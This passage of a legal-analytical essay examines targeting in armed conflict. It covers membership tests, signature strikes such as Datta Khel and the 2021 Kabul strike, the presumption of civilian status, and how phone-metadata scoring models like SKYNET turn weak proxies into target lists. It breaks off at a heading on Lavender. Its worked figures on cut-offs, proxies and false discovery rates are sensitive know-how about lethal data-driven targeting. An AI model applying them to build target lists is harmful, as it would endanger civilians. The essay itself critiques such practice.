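The United States uses a broader membership test than the ICRC does. In 2016 the government said that it may target someone who is "formally or functionally" a member of a group it is fighting. *Rethinking direct participation in hostilities and continuous combat function* (Mignot-Mahdavi, 2023) quotes the factors the government considers, which include whether the person performs functions like those of a country's armed forces, gives or carries out orders within the group, or has done things that "reliably connote meaningful integration into the group". Armed forces employ cooks, clerks and mechanics, so people who do these jobs for an armed group can be targets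 under the American test.

For civilians outside the group, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual calls for weighing the circumstances as a whole instead of applying three fixed tests. It also rejects the "revolving door", by which civilians who take part repeatedly would regain protection between acts. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, prefers this approach and criticises the ICRC for giving humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. The American approach is more flexible, but it also gives an analyst more ways to conclude that someone is a target. Several of the Manual's membership factors concern where people travel and with whom, and phone records show both.

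Israel's Supreme Court took a different approach in its December 2006 ruling on the army's policy of targeted killing. It applied the law of international armed conflict and held that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were civilians. The court rejected the government's argument that the words "for such time" were not part of customary law, holding that all of Article 51(3) was custom, but it interpreted those words broadly. Under its interpretation, a civilian who takes part in hostilities once or sporadically and then withdraws regains protection, but one who has made an armed organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts does not regain it during the short rests between them, because the court regarded each rest as preparation for the next act.

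The court also counted planning or ordering attacks as direct participation. It treated people who sell food to fighters or give a group general financial support as indirect participants, who keep their protection. Its position is therefore close to the ICRC's on who may be a target and closer to the American one on how long they remain one.

The judgment set conditions for any killing. The army needs well-founded information about the person's identity and activities, and must not kill someone it could arrest without undue risk. After an attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army chose the right person and whether the attack was justified. The court made the legality of each strike depend on its facts, rather than approving or banning targeted killing in general. An army cannot meet the requirement for well-founded information by showing only that a man belongs in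 the same statistical group as known fighters, because the court required information about what he himself had done.

### A proposal to narrow the membership test

Mignot-Mahdavi argues in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the continuous combat function criterion protects too few people, whereas most critics complain that it protects too many. The ICRC allows an attacker to infer a combat function without having seen the person fight, so a state can base that inference on the person's age, location, gatherings and communications.

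One of the strikes that Mignot-Mahdavi examines took place near the Malian village of Bounty on 3 January 2021. French forces had watched a motorcycle with two riders join about 40 adult men in an isolated area. They observed the area for an hour and a half, saw no women or children, and concluded from this and other intelligence that the men belonged to an armed group. The UN mission in Mali later found that the men had gathered for a wedding, where men and women customarily spend part of the celebration apart. It counted 19 civilians and three members of an armed group among the 22 dead. France maintained that it had hit only lawful targets.

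In September 2015, an American-led coalition bombed Basim Razzo's family home in Mosul after misidentifying it, and announced that it had destroyed a car-bomb factory. Razzo, who survived, had spent his evenings watching car reviews on YouTube. Mignot-Mahdavi thinks his internet activity probably led to the strike but cites no targeting record to support this, so the reason for the mistake is unconfirmed.

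The proposed remedy would require evidence that a person has repeatedly taken a direct part in violent acts, and further evidence of a combat role. Behaviour such as attending a meeting could be supporting evidence but would never be enough alone. The Bounty strike would have failed this test unless France held evidence about the past conduct of the men it attacked.

States can object that an armed group could train a hundred recruits in a camp, and its enemy would have to wait until each had fought more than once, although those recruits could attack the enemy's own new soldiers in their barracks. The wording also fits some roles badly, because a commander who only gives orders or a lookout who only makes phone calls may never commit a violent act. Defining "violent acts" to include these contributions to an attack would solve this problem but not the one about recruits. Mignot-Mahdavi offers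 the formula as a starting point and invites others to improve on it.

### From a data trail to a lawful target

A score built from months of phone records reflects a lasting pattern of contact and movement, so it is poor evidence that a civilian is taking part in hostilities at a given moment. In the ICRC's view, the only people an army may list for attack at any time are members of the enemy's forces. A civilian who sometimes fights will usually have regained protection by the time the army finds him. The Israeli and American approaches allow more time for an attack, but the army must still show that the person belongs to an armed group or repeatedly takes part in the fighting.

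Suppose that an armed group controls part of a city, where two men leave the same data trail. For six months each has called the same six people several times a week. Both phones have travelled at night to places where the group was fighting, and both have often gone silent for hours. Each man changed his phone in March. One of them fires mortars for the group, and the other is a medic who treats its wounded. To attack either man as a member with a combat function, an army would have to establish five things:

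1. He is the person who carried the phone.
2. The people he called belong to the group.
3. He has a lasting role in the group.
4. That role consists of taking a direct part in hostilities.
5. He still has that role when the attack takes place.

The records can be good evidence for the first point if the phone spends most nights at the man's home and a recording matches his voice. The second point depends on how the army identified the six contacts. A captured membership list would be strong evidence. But if the army identified them from their own contacts, it may have made the same kind of mistake six times, and those mistakes would count against both men.

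The inference is sound on the third point, including for the medic. Six months of regular calls and journeys to the fighting are good evidence of a lasting connection to the group, and he does work for it, so software that detects this connection is correct.

The inference fails at the fourth point. Both men went to the fighting, one to fire mortars and the other to collect the wounded. Another six months of the same records would not distinguish them, because both would keep producing the same data. A wider membership test would not make the medic a target either, because medical personnel have special protection, which Melzer notes they lose only if they commit hostile or harmful acts outside their medical role. Even a drone image of the medic with a rifle would not show that he had lost this protection, since the law allows medics to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients.

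To tell the men apart, the army needs evidence of what each man does. It might have footage of one man firing, a captured duty roster, or a recorded call in which he asks for the range to a target. When they travel could also help distinguish them, if one man always arrives before the shooting starts and the other after it ends, but a medic may travel with the fighters.

Schmitt argues that borderline conduct should count as direct participation, because civilians who choose to involve themselves in a conflict should bear the risk. That argument applies when an attacker knows what someone did but is unsure how the law classifies it. In this example, the army does not know what either man did, and the medic has not chosen to do anything that would make him lose his protection.

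The fifth point can fail for the mortar man too. If he left the group in May and went back to driving a taxi, his calls from the winter would still raise his score unless the system discounted old records. He might also keep calling two of the six because they are his cousins. The ICRC accepts that someone can leave a group simply by returning to civilian life, which may leave little trace in phone data.

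If the second man were the mortar man's brother instead of a medic, the third point would fail as well. Brothers who live together share an address and many contacts, and one may drive the other to the edge of the fighting without any role in the group. The ICRC rules out family ties as a basis for membership. A model can still count kinship as evidence of membership, even without data on who is related to whom, because relatives tend to call the same people and sleep in the same places.

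Phone records can sometimes provide evidence of conduct. Suppose that on three nights a phone on a hill above a supply road calls an ambush party just after a convoy passes, and the party attacks minutes later. The place, timing and result suggest that the caller is a lookout. If the phone makes a fourth call as another convoy goes by, the army has a strong case that its user is directly participating in hostilities at that moment. Once the caller has gone home, the ICRC's rule would require the army to show that he holds a lasting combat role, and the calls from those three nights may not be enough.

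## Signature strikes and what behaviour can prove

A lookout can be a lawful target even if nobody in the attacking army knows his name. In its drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, the United States went further and attacked unidentified people because they behaved as it expected fighters to behave.

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern, or "signature", linked to fighters. A strike on a named individual is a personality strike. Soldiers in an ordinary battle also shoot at strangers, but usually because they see them firing a weapon or laying a mine, which is itself direct participation in hostilities. A signature may be only a clue to such conduct, as when armed men gather at a remote compound. In practice, the term covers attacks on unidentified men who are loading rockets onto a truck or just sitting in a truck with rifles.

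### The campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen

From 2002 to 2007 the Bush administration mostly targeted named leaders, according to Stanford/NYU's *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 study drawing on interviews with survivors and relatives. President Bush relaxed the rules in early 2008, according to a New York Times account quoted in *Geographical Imaginations* (2012), a blog by the geographer Derek Gregory. American forces no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity. They could strike a convoy that looked like one carrying leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

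When a CIA official explained signature strikes to President Obama, he reportedly answered, "That's not good enough for me." But he let them continue in Pakistan and extended them to Yemen in April 2012. The United States carried out 292 drone strikes in Pakistan in Obama's first three and a half years, compared with about 50 under Bush.

Nobody outside the government knows how many of these were signature strikes. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller says in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) that the vast majority were. He cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010 were senior enough for the United States to have known who they were. That figure counts people rather than strikes, and a strike on one named leader may also kill several unnamed guards. Heller also cites an American official who said in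 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. If so, the method did find important fighters, but the comparison leaves out everyone else who died.

The government never published its list of signatures. According to *Living Under Drones*, some officials joked that the CIA would take three men doing jumping jacks for a terrorist training camp.

In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the administration counted the dead in a way that kept civilian figures low. According to the passage ProPublica quotes, officials treated "all military-age males in a strike zone" as fighters unless explicit intelligence later proved them innocent. Officials defended this as simple logic, since people in an area of known terrorist activity were "probably up to no good". Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept (2015)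 that the government was "turning the exception into the rule", because the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt.

The government rejected the report in 2016, saying that it did not deem every military-age man near a target to be a combatant. The doctoral thesis *International law and lethal drone strikes* (Brookman-Byrne, 2018) concludes that nobody can be certain whether US forces ever chose targets on this basis alone. The 2012 report concerned how officials classified people after a strike. Classifying all such men as combatants afterwards would not make a lawful strike unlawful, but it would stop a government from noticing many of its mistakes.

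### The strike at Datta Khel

On 17 March 2011, missiles from an American drone hit a gathering of about 40 men at a bus depot in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan. The men were holding a jirga, a meeting at which elders settle disputes, about a nearby chromite mine. Witnesses told the Stanford and NYU researchers that the men sat in two large circles about 12 feet apart. Most were government-appointed tribal leaders, and officials and local police also attended. Four men from a Taliban group were reportedly there too, because the elders could not settle the dispute without them. A Pakistani brigadier said the army had known about the meeting for ten days.

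Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, has collected conflicting accounts of who died.

| Account | Dead | Fighters among them |
|---|---|---|
| US officials | About half the number villagers gave | All |
| Associated Press investigation | 42 | 4 |
| Taliban sources, soon after the strike | 26 | 12 |
| Internal record of the local Pakistani authority | 41 | None listed |

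Shah, a journalist who grew up in Waziristan, cites a Pakistani intelligence official who counted four fighters, one of them a local commander, and 29 elders and tribesmen. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from physical and visual evidence, puts the toll at at least 43 civilians. The Associated Press figure has the best support, because its reporters obtained the names of all 42 dead. The American estimate relied on the number of people visible in the drone's video.

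An American official later said that some of the dead were clearly connected to al-Qaeda and that all of them "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to it. For most of the dead, the official's evidence was that they had behaved like fighters. The official also called the men heavily armed, but civilians in the region commonly own guns and the meeting included police. If four of the men were fighters, the attackers had to weigh the likely deaths of the others as harm to civilians, but treating the whole gathering as militants left out that step.

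Three months after the Datta Khel strike, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year, a period that included the strike.

Shah calls the attack a signature strike, but the pattern of behaviour may not fully explain it. Airwars records an official's reported claim that it was retaliation for Pakistan's imprisonment of a CIA contractor, whom a court had released shortly before, possibly the previous day. Forensic Architecture says that drones had been over the town for two days and must have seen the jirga meeting on the first day. The people watching either did not recognise the jirga as an ordinary institution of the region or recognised it and attacked anyway.

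### Heller's classification

Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, was among the first to examine the legality of signature strikes in detail. UCLA International Institute (2013) reports a lecture in which Heller explained the method. For a strike to be lawful, the alleged behaviour must be enough to make someone a lawful target, and the evidence must be good enough to show that it occurred.

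Heller applied this test to about 14 signatures that officials or journalists had described. The table lists the main ones and the rule each depends on.

| Reported signature | Heller's view | Basis in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | Adequate | Direct participation |
| Transporting weapons | Adequate | Direct participation, but for the ICRC only as part of a specific operation |
| Handling explosives | Adequate | Direct participation, but the ICRC protects people who only make or store bombs |
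| Al-Qaeda compound or training camp | Adequate | The site is a military objective |
| Armed men travelling towards the fighting | Depends on the facts | Direct participation if they are on their way to an attack |
| Running a training camp | Depends on the facts | Direct participation if the training is for a specific attack |
| Training to join al-Qaeda | Depends on the facts | Membership, if the recruit is to have a combat role |
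| Facilitating terrorist activity | Depends on the facts | Direct participation for some kinds of help |
| Being a military-age man in an area of terrorist activity | Inadequate | None |
| Consorting with known militants | Inadequate | At most, weak evidence of membership |
| Armed men in trucks in an al-Qaeda area | Inadequate | None without evidence of a combat role or an attack |
| "Suspicious" compound in such an area | Inadequate | None unless it is shown to have a military use |

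Even the adequate signatures have limits. Heller says that an army cannot attack people simply for carrying guns, since nearly all men in Yemen do. The army may attack a compound used mainly by civilians only while the compound serves a military purpose.

Brookman-Byrne finds some of Heller's approvals too generous, because many people who transport weapons or handle explosives are protected under the ICRC's tests. A training camp is a lawful target, but not everyone inside it necessarily is. An attacker still needs evidence about the people there, or must count them as possible civilian casualties. Under the broader American membership test, presence at a camp is evidence that someone belongs to the group.

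The signature "facilitating" is too broad to show whether someone is a lawful target. In Heller's view, it would cover people who may be attacked because they guide fighters through enemy territory, gather military intelligence there or supply ammunition during a battle. It would also cover a recruiter, a financier and a family that gives fighters a bed for the night, who are all still protected from attack. An analyst who reports only that a man is a facilitator has not given a commander enough information to decide whether he may be attacked.

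Some signatures are inadequate because many civilians match them. Age and sex show at most that a man could fight. A fighter's brother, doctor and landlord all associate with a known militant, as did the elders at Datta Khel, who needed the Taliban's agreement to settle a dispute over a mine. Brookman-Byrne thinks the American view is more permissive on this point, since the Defense Department's manual accepts travelling with members of a group as possible evidence of membership. Even on that view, one shared journey would be weak evidence.

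A video of a man at a militia's checkpoint may show that he belongs to the militia, but not that the militia is at war with the United States. In *The DoJ White Paper's Fatal International Law Flaw* (Opinio Juris, 2013), Heller disputes the American assumption that al-Qaeda and its "associated forces" formed a single armed group.

Heller's second question, about the quality of the evidence, is often harder to answer than the first. International law sets no agreed level of certainty for attacking an unknown person. An army usually has to follow someone over time and draw on intercepted calls and informants to establish that he belongs to a group. Heller doubts that the United States had such sources in much of Pakistan's tribal areas and Yemen, or would have used them on the low-ranking men who were most of those killed.

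The list of signatures is uncertain. Brookman-Byrne traces the signature about armed men in trucks to a single website article, and it is not clear from the article that this was the reason for the strike it describes. The signature about consorting with militants comes from one anonymous official. Heller's classification is therefore a good guide to what each signature would justify, but it cannot show how often US forces relied on the unlawful ones. Brookman-Byrne could not identify any signature strike that certainly broke the rule of distinction.

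### What the defence of signature strikes proves

No rule of IHL requires an attacker to know a target's name. Civilians lose protection because of what they do, so an army may attack an unknown man who is firing a mortar. Brookman-Byrne points out that the treaties support such attacks more clearly than attacks on known members of armed groups, because the membership rule comes from later interpretation. *Drone Strikes* (Groves 2013), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, defends the wider American campaign by arguing that a state may use lethal force against an enemy belligerent in an armed conflict.

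Conduct can also be better evidence than a name. On 2 September 2010 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan bombed a convoy in Takhar province and announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, who was working on a parliamentary candidate's campaign. Nine other campaign workers died with him. The special forces had followed a phone they believed was Amin's, and Clark was told, "We were not tracking the names, we were targeting the telephones." The force maintained that it had hit the right man. A crew that had watched an unknown man fire a mortar would have had far stronger evidence.

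These arguments establish that anonymity alone does not make a strike unlawful, and that clear evidence of fighting can be enough. They leave open whether a particular signature describes fighting, and whether the people on the screen were doing what the crew thought. The mortar example justifies attacks on people who fire mortars, but it lends little support to an attack on armed men in a truck, because civilians in the same district also travel armed.

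Anonymity also makes a suspicion harder to check. If an analyst has a name, colleagues or local contacts may know that the person is an election worker or a policeman. An analyst who has only a figure on a video may have nothing to check the suspicion against except more video.

### Ordinary acts in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, US forces looking for another attacker watched a car for eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He made several stops and loaded containers of water, which the people watching took for explosives. A drone then fired on the car in the courtyard of his home.

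The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest was two. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists three of Ahmadi's children among the dead.

The military meant to hit people behind the airport attack, but it picked out Ahmadi largely by what he did. Everything he did was consistent with preparing a car bomb and with a working day at an aid organisation. Eight hours of surveillance gave the analysts more observations but did not help them tell these explanations apart. To test the suspicion, they needed to look for behaviour that would be expected of a bomber but not of an aid worker.

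For weeks the Pentagon defended the strike as a success. On 17 September it admitted that the dead were civilians, and the general in charge of US forces in the region called the attack a "tragic mistake", as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a second review by people outside the chain of command that had planned the strike. Said's team interviewed 29 people and examined the information the strike team had used.

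Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that Said, the Pentagon investigator, blamed the Kabul drone strike on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct amounting to criminal negligence. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, but Said thought that analysts could easily have missed this at the time. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes him telling reporters, "I had the luxury of time", whereas the strike team had only hours.

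The finding that nobody broke the law could be right, because the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. But outsiders cannot check this, because the full report is classified. The Intercept (2021) notes that the Pentagon released only a one-page summary, which left out the intelligence that first led the team to the car.

A Predator drone crew had made a similar mistake in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province in 2010 while following three vehicles. At first the crew called the people in them "passengers" and "guys". According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, they routinely said "military-age males" after the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a rifle. The crew also took the passengers' prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed at least 23 people, all of whom the crew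 later recognised as civilians.

### Strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. After a Pentagon briefing that October, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told lawmakers they did not need to identify the people on board before striking. As in Pakistan, outsiders have to ask whether the route, the engines and the packages on deck distinguish the target from other boats.

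The legal objection is more basic, because even certain proof of the cargo would not make a strike lawful. The Trump administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a claim many legal experts reject. Outside armed conflict, human rights law permits a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life. Heller concluded that most signature strikes that IHL allows would violate human rights law. Even in an armed conflict, shipping drugs for sale would at most help finance a group, and financiers keep their protection from attack.

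### When software learns the signature

A written signature fits in a sentence, such as "men loading weapons onto a truck at the front", so a lawyer can ask Heller's first question about it before a strike. A trained model has no such sentence, because it combines many features and gives some more weight than others.

Suppose a simple model gives three points for calling a suspect, two for changing phones, two for travelling at night and one for switching the phone off, and flags anyone with five points. One man reaches five by calling a suspect and changing his phone. Another has never called a suspect but reaches five through the other three features. They have the same score but match different signatures, and a lawyer would have to assess each signature separately. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion combinations. In more complex models, the weight of one feature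 also depends on the others, so even the designers may be unable to describe the pattern in plain words.

Intelligence staff were already drawing signatures from data during the drone campaigns. A Yemeni family who sued over the deaths of two relatives alleged that US forces had picked out three unidentified men through a suspicious pattern in metadata. The appeals court recorded the allegation in its opinion, available on FindLaw, but dismissed the case without deciding whether it was true. The journalist Gareth Porter, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, made a related criticism that the phone analysis behind target lists in Afghanistan counted calls and visits between people but did not show what kind of relationship they had, so it drew in civilians who knew insurgents.

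Software has one advantage over the drone crews in Kabul and Uruzgan, whose interpretation of what they were seeing became more fixed as they watched. A fixed model treats the same data the same way every time, and engineers can test it on old cases to find out how often it is wrong. That test requires reliable records of who was a fighter. If engineers used strike records that counted every dead man of military age as a combatant, the elders of Datta Khel would appear in the data as fighters, and a model that flagged a similar jirga would be scored as correct.

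## Probability scores and the rule of doubt

Even a model trained on accurate records will give some civilians high scores, so an army that attacks people because of their scores always acts with some doubt. Under Article 50(1) of AP I, if an attacker doubts whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) has a similar rule for buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. Under the ICRC's 2009 Guidance, a civilian also keeps protection when it is unclear whether their actions amount to direct participation.

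The treaty does not define doubt. If the slightest doubt were enough to protect someone, an army could hardly ever attack fighters who wear no uniform, but if the doubt had to be overwhelming, the rule would protect almost nobody the army had some reason to suspect.

### How much doubt protects a person

Several states have narrowed the rule. Britain applies it only when there is "substantial doubt". Under Norway's military manual, commanders weigh the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of holding back, so they may act on weaker evidence when waiting would be dangerous. Denmark's manual describes cases in which the presumption does not apply. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, cite these positions in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) to argue that AP I contains no true presumption about people.

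Nasu and Watts note that Article 52 uses "presumed" for buildings, whereas Article 50 uses "considered" for people. The drafters chose "considered" to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war and to make the text easier for soldiers to understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that Article 50 requires soldiers to act honestly on the information they have, not to treat everyone as a civilian until evidence proves otherwise. The drafting history supports them on the choice of word, but the practical difference is small, because a soldier who must "consider" a doubtful person a civilian may not attack that person, which is also what a presumption would require.

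Courts and military manuals usually apply the standard of what a reasonable commander would have believed. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the target was a combatant. This test excuses a mistake a careful officer could have made, but not one caused by ignoring available information. It does not specify how sure the officer must be, and two reasonable commanders could disagree about the same file.

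Much of the case for tolerating doubt concerns soldiers in combat, who may have seconds to decide whether a stranger is about to shoot them. An officer who sets the cut-off score for a list of thousands of names will often have time to look for more evidence about the doubtful ones, though a fighter whom the army leaves alone in the meantime may kill someone.

The presumption may also be customary law, which would bind states outside AP I, such as the United States and Israel, but this is unsettled. The ICRC's study of customary law discusses the presumption favourably but does not list it as a rule. In either case, Israel's army bears a heavy burden of proof under domestic law because of the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling on targeted killing.

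### The American reversal of 2023

From its first edition in 2015, the US Law of War Manual rejected the rule of doubt. It stated that "no presumption of civilian status exists" in customary law and warned that such a presumption would encourage enemies to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that the presumption does not subject combat to courtroom rules of evidence.

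In its announcement, the Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they had. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, said the presumption already reflected US practice, but a later post on Articles of War questioned this. Nasu and Watts object that the new text goes further than AP I because it presumes that everyone is protected, not only people whose status is in doubt.

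A former military lawyer raises a more practical problem in another Articles of War post on the revision. Targeting almost always involves some doubt, and a legal adviser who tells a commander to presume that a target is a civilian will have to explain how much certainty overcomes the presumption. The manual does not specify a threshold, and its word "indicates" could describe a 60 per cent probability as easily as a 95 per cent one. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, likewise concludes that the revision significantly changed the Pentagon's interpretation of the law but created confusion about how to implement it.

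The presumption also needs staff who can apply it. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm against the advice of senior officers, although it may be partly restored.

### The case for and against a percentage

No treaty gives a percentage, but an army that uses a scoring model has to choose a cut-off for putting people on its target list. At present an officer can choose that number in secret. A legal minimum would make decisions more consistent, give lawyers a definite standard to advise on, and let outsiders compare an army's practice with its promises.

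One objection to requiring a minimum probability is that most battlefield evidence does not come with one. An officer with an informant's tip and a blurred image of a rifle could write down "85 per cent", but the figure would only make a guess look precise. The right level of certainty may also depend on the circumstances, since a driver speeding towards a checkpoint leaves less room for caution than a man asleep at home. Officers can also come to treat the minimum as permission to strike, and may stop investigating once a target reaches 90 per cent, even if one more phone call would settle the question.

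These objections apply more to a numerical threshold for individual decisions than to one for a model. When an army scores a whole population, it can at least try to estimate what share of the people it flags are civilians. A legal maximum for that share would rule out the worst systems without making everyone above the cut-off a lawful target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, suggests that existing law may already set an outer limit. If a system flags an extremely high proportion of civilians and its operators do not correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

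### How weak clues become a high score

Wolf distinguishes two kinds of feature that a system can use to classify people. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group in a way that amounts to direct participation in hostilities. A proxy feature only correlates with such a fact. A soldier's uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the armed forces and not because of what they wear. Uniforms are usually excellent proxies, since armies issue them to their own members and have reasons to stop others from wearing them.

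No such proxy exists for an armed group that hides among civilians, so a model combines many weak ones. In Wolf's example, someone with all ten of a system's proxy features has a 90 per cent probability of being a target. With nine, the probability drops to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it may be 70 per cent. A feature can also lower the probability. If the group has almost no female members, being a woman might reduce it to 0.1 per cent.

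Combining several traits means multiplying odds. Take a hypothetical territory of 2.3 million people, 30,000 of whom are fighters. Before an army knows anything else about a resident, the odds that the person is a fighter are about 1 to 76, a probability of 1.3 per cent. Suppose each of six traits is three times as common among fighters as among civilians. If the traits are independent, each trait a person has triples the odds. One trait raises the probability to about 4 per cent, four raise it to 52 per cent, and all six raise it to 91 per cent.

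The independence condition is hard to meet. A family that flees its home changes address, may lose a phone, and may share another with relatives. Treating these as three separate clues counts one event three times. If the six traits carried only as much information as three independent ones, the true probability would be 26 per cent instead of 91.

Training can correct for traits that fighters and civilians share in the training examples, but not for changes that come later. Suppose that before a war 15 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians moved house often. If bombing then forces 80 per cent of both groups to keep moving, frequent moves no longer help distinguish fighters from civilians, but a model trained on the earlier data will still raise the score of everyone who moves often.

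A score from 1 to 100 is not necessarily a probability. A model may rank people in a sensible order and still give a score of 80 to a group in which only half are fighters. The score can serve as a probability only after someone has checked what share of the people with each score are fighters.

### Few fighters among many civilians

Suppose that a model in the same hypothetical territory detects 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. It flags 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters and 22,700 of the 2.27 million civilians. Only 54 per cent of the 49,700 people it flags are fighters.

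The model's false positive rate, the share of all civilians whom it wrongly flags, is 1 per cent. Its false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are civilians, is 46 per cent. Because there are 76 civilians for every fighter, the model flags almost as many civilians as fighters, even though it flags only 1 per cent of the civilians and nearly all the fighters. If the army wants 90 per cent of the people on its list to be fighters and still wants to detect 27,000 fighters, the list can include only 3,000 civilians, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.13 per cent.

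The rule of doubt mainly concerns the false discovery rate, because a commander with a name on a list needs to know how likely that person is to be a civilian. The false positive rate measures the risk to civilians in general. Even careful writers switch between the two rates. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a method misclassifies, but uses the false discovery rate in worked examples, such as one where "two out of ten" people classified as targets are false positives. In the hypothetical territory, an error rate of "one in a hundred" would put 22,700 civilians on the list under Wolf's definition, but about 270 under the meaning used in the examples.

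An officer can reduce the number of civilians on the list by raising the cut-off score, but the list will then miss more fighters. In one of Wolf's examples, a strict cut-off produces a list that is 99 per cent accurate but leaves out half of the real targets. The table uses made-up detection rates to show what four cut-offs might do in the hypothetical territory.

| Cut-off | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of the list | Fighters as a share of the names added |
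|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 15,000 | 15,000 | 1,135 | 93% | – |
| Strict | 22,500 | 7,500 | 5,675 | 80% | 62% |
| Medium | 27,000 | 3,000 | 22,700 | 54% | 21% |
| Loose | 29,100 | 900 | 90,800 | 24% | 3% |

The last column matters most for the law, because Article 50 protects "a person". The army cannot use strong evidence against the people at the top of the list to make up for weak evidence against those at the bottom. If an officer relaxes the cut-off from very strict to strict, the list as a whole is still 80 per cent fighters, but only 62 per cent of the people just added are fighters, and the lowest-scoring among them are probably even less likely to be.

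### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to solve a harder version of this problem in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked slides, dated June 2012, on an experiment to find al-Qaeda's couriers from phone metadata. The experiment covered about 55 million phone identifiers that the agency had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The analysts knew of seven courier phones. They described each phone's behaviour with 80 features, including how much it travelled, and trained a model to recognise phones that behaved like those seven.

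The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. To test it, the analysts held back one courier phone at a time, trained the model on the others, and checked whether it could pick out the missing one. They compared the couriers with 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the randomly chosen phones. After the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, the figure fell to 0.008 per cent.

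Both percentages are false positive rates. Of 55 million phones, 0.18 per cent is about 99,000 (the figure in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*) and 0.008 per cent is about 4,400. The slides do not include a false discovery rate, the share of flagged phones that were flagged wrongly, and nobody could calculate one without knowing how many couriers there were. If 1,000 of the phones had belonged to couriers, the better model would have flagged 500 of them and about 4,400 phones belonging to other people, so about nine in ten flags would have been wrong.

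Even the false positive rates are unreliable. In a sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008 per cent is only eight phones. Seven known couriers are also too few to represent all the others, especially if the agency found them because they were connected. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies data on human rights abuses, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the model, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

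The analysts were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, since a random selection of 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. This shows that the model picked up something of interest to the agency, but a person under surveillance is not necessarily a courier. Among the phones that had been taken to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

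There is no public evidence that SKYNET ever put anyone on a list for attack. The technology site Ars Technica suggested that it might have led to thousands of wrongful deaths. A Guardian column reproduced on cur.at replies that the slides describe preliminary results, and that an agency looking for couriers wants to follow them to their leaders, not kill them. The column counts Zaidan as a success because he had interviewed Osama bin Laden and was in contact with al-Qaeda, as a courier would be.

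The column is right that the slides do not show a system for choosing targets, but its defence of the Zaidan result also shows why such a model would be unsuitable for that. A person in contact with al-Qaeda may be a useful lead, but a journalist who interviews its leader is a civilian, and even a real courier is not automatically a lawful target under the ICRC's tests. Attacking 4,400 people who were mistakenly flagged would kill civilians, whereas following them up as leads would waste analysts' time and invade those people's privacy.

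### How Lavender rates people

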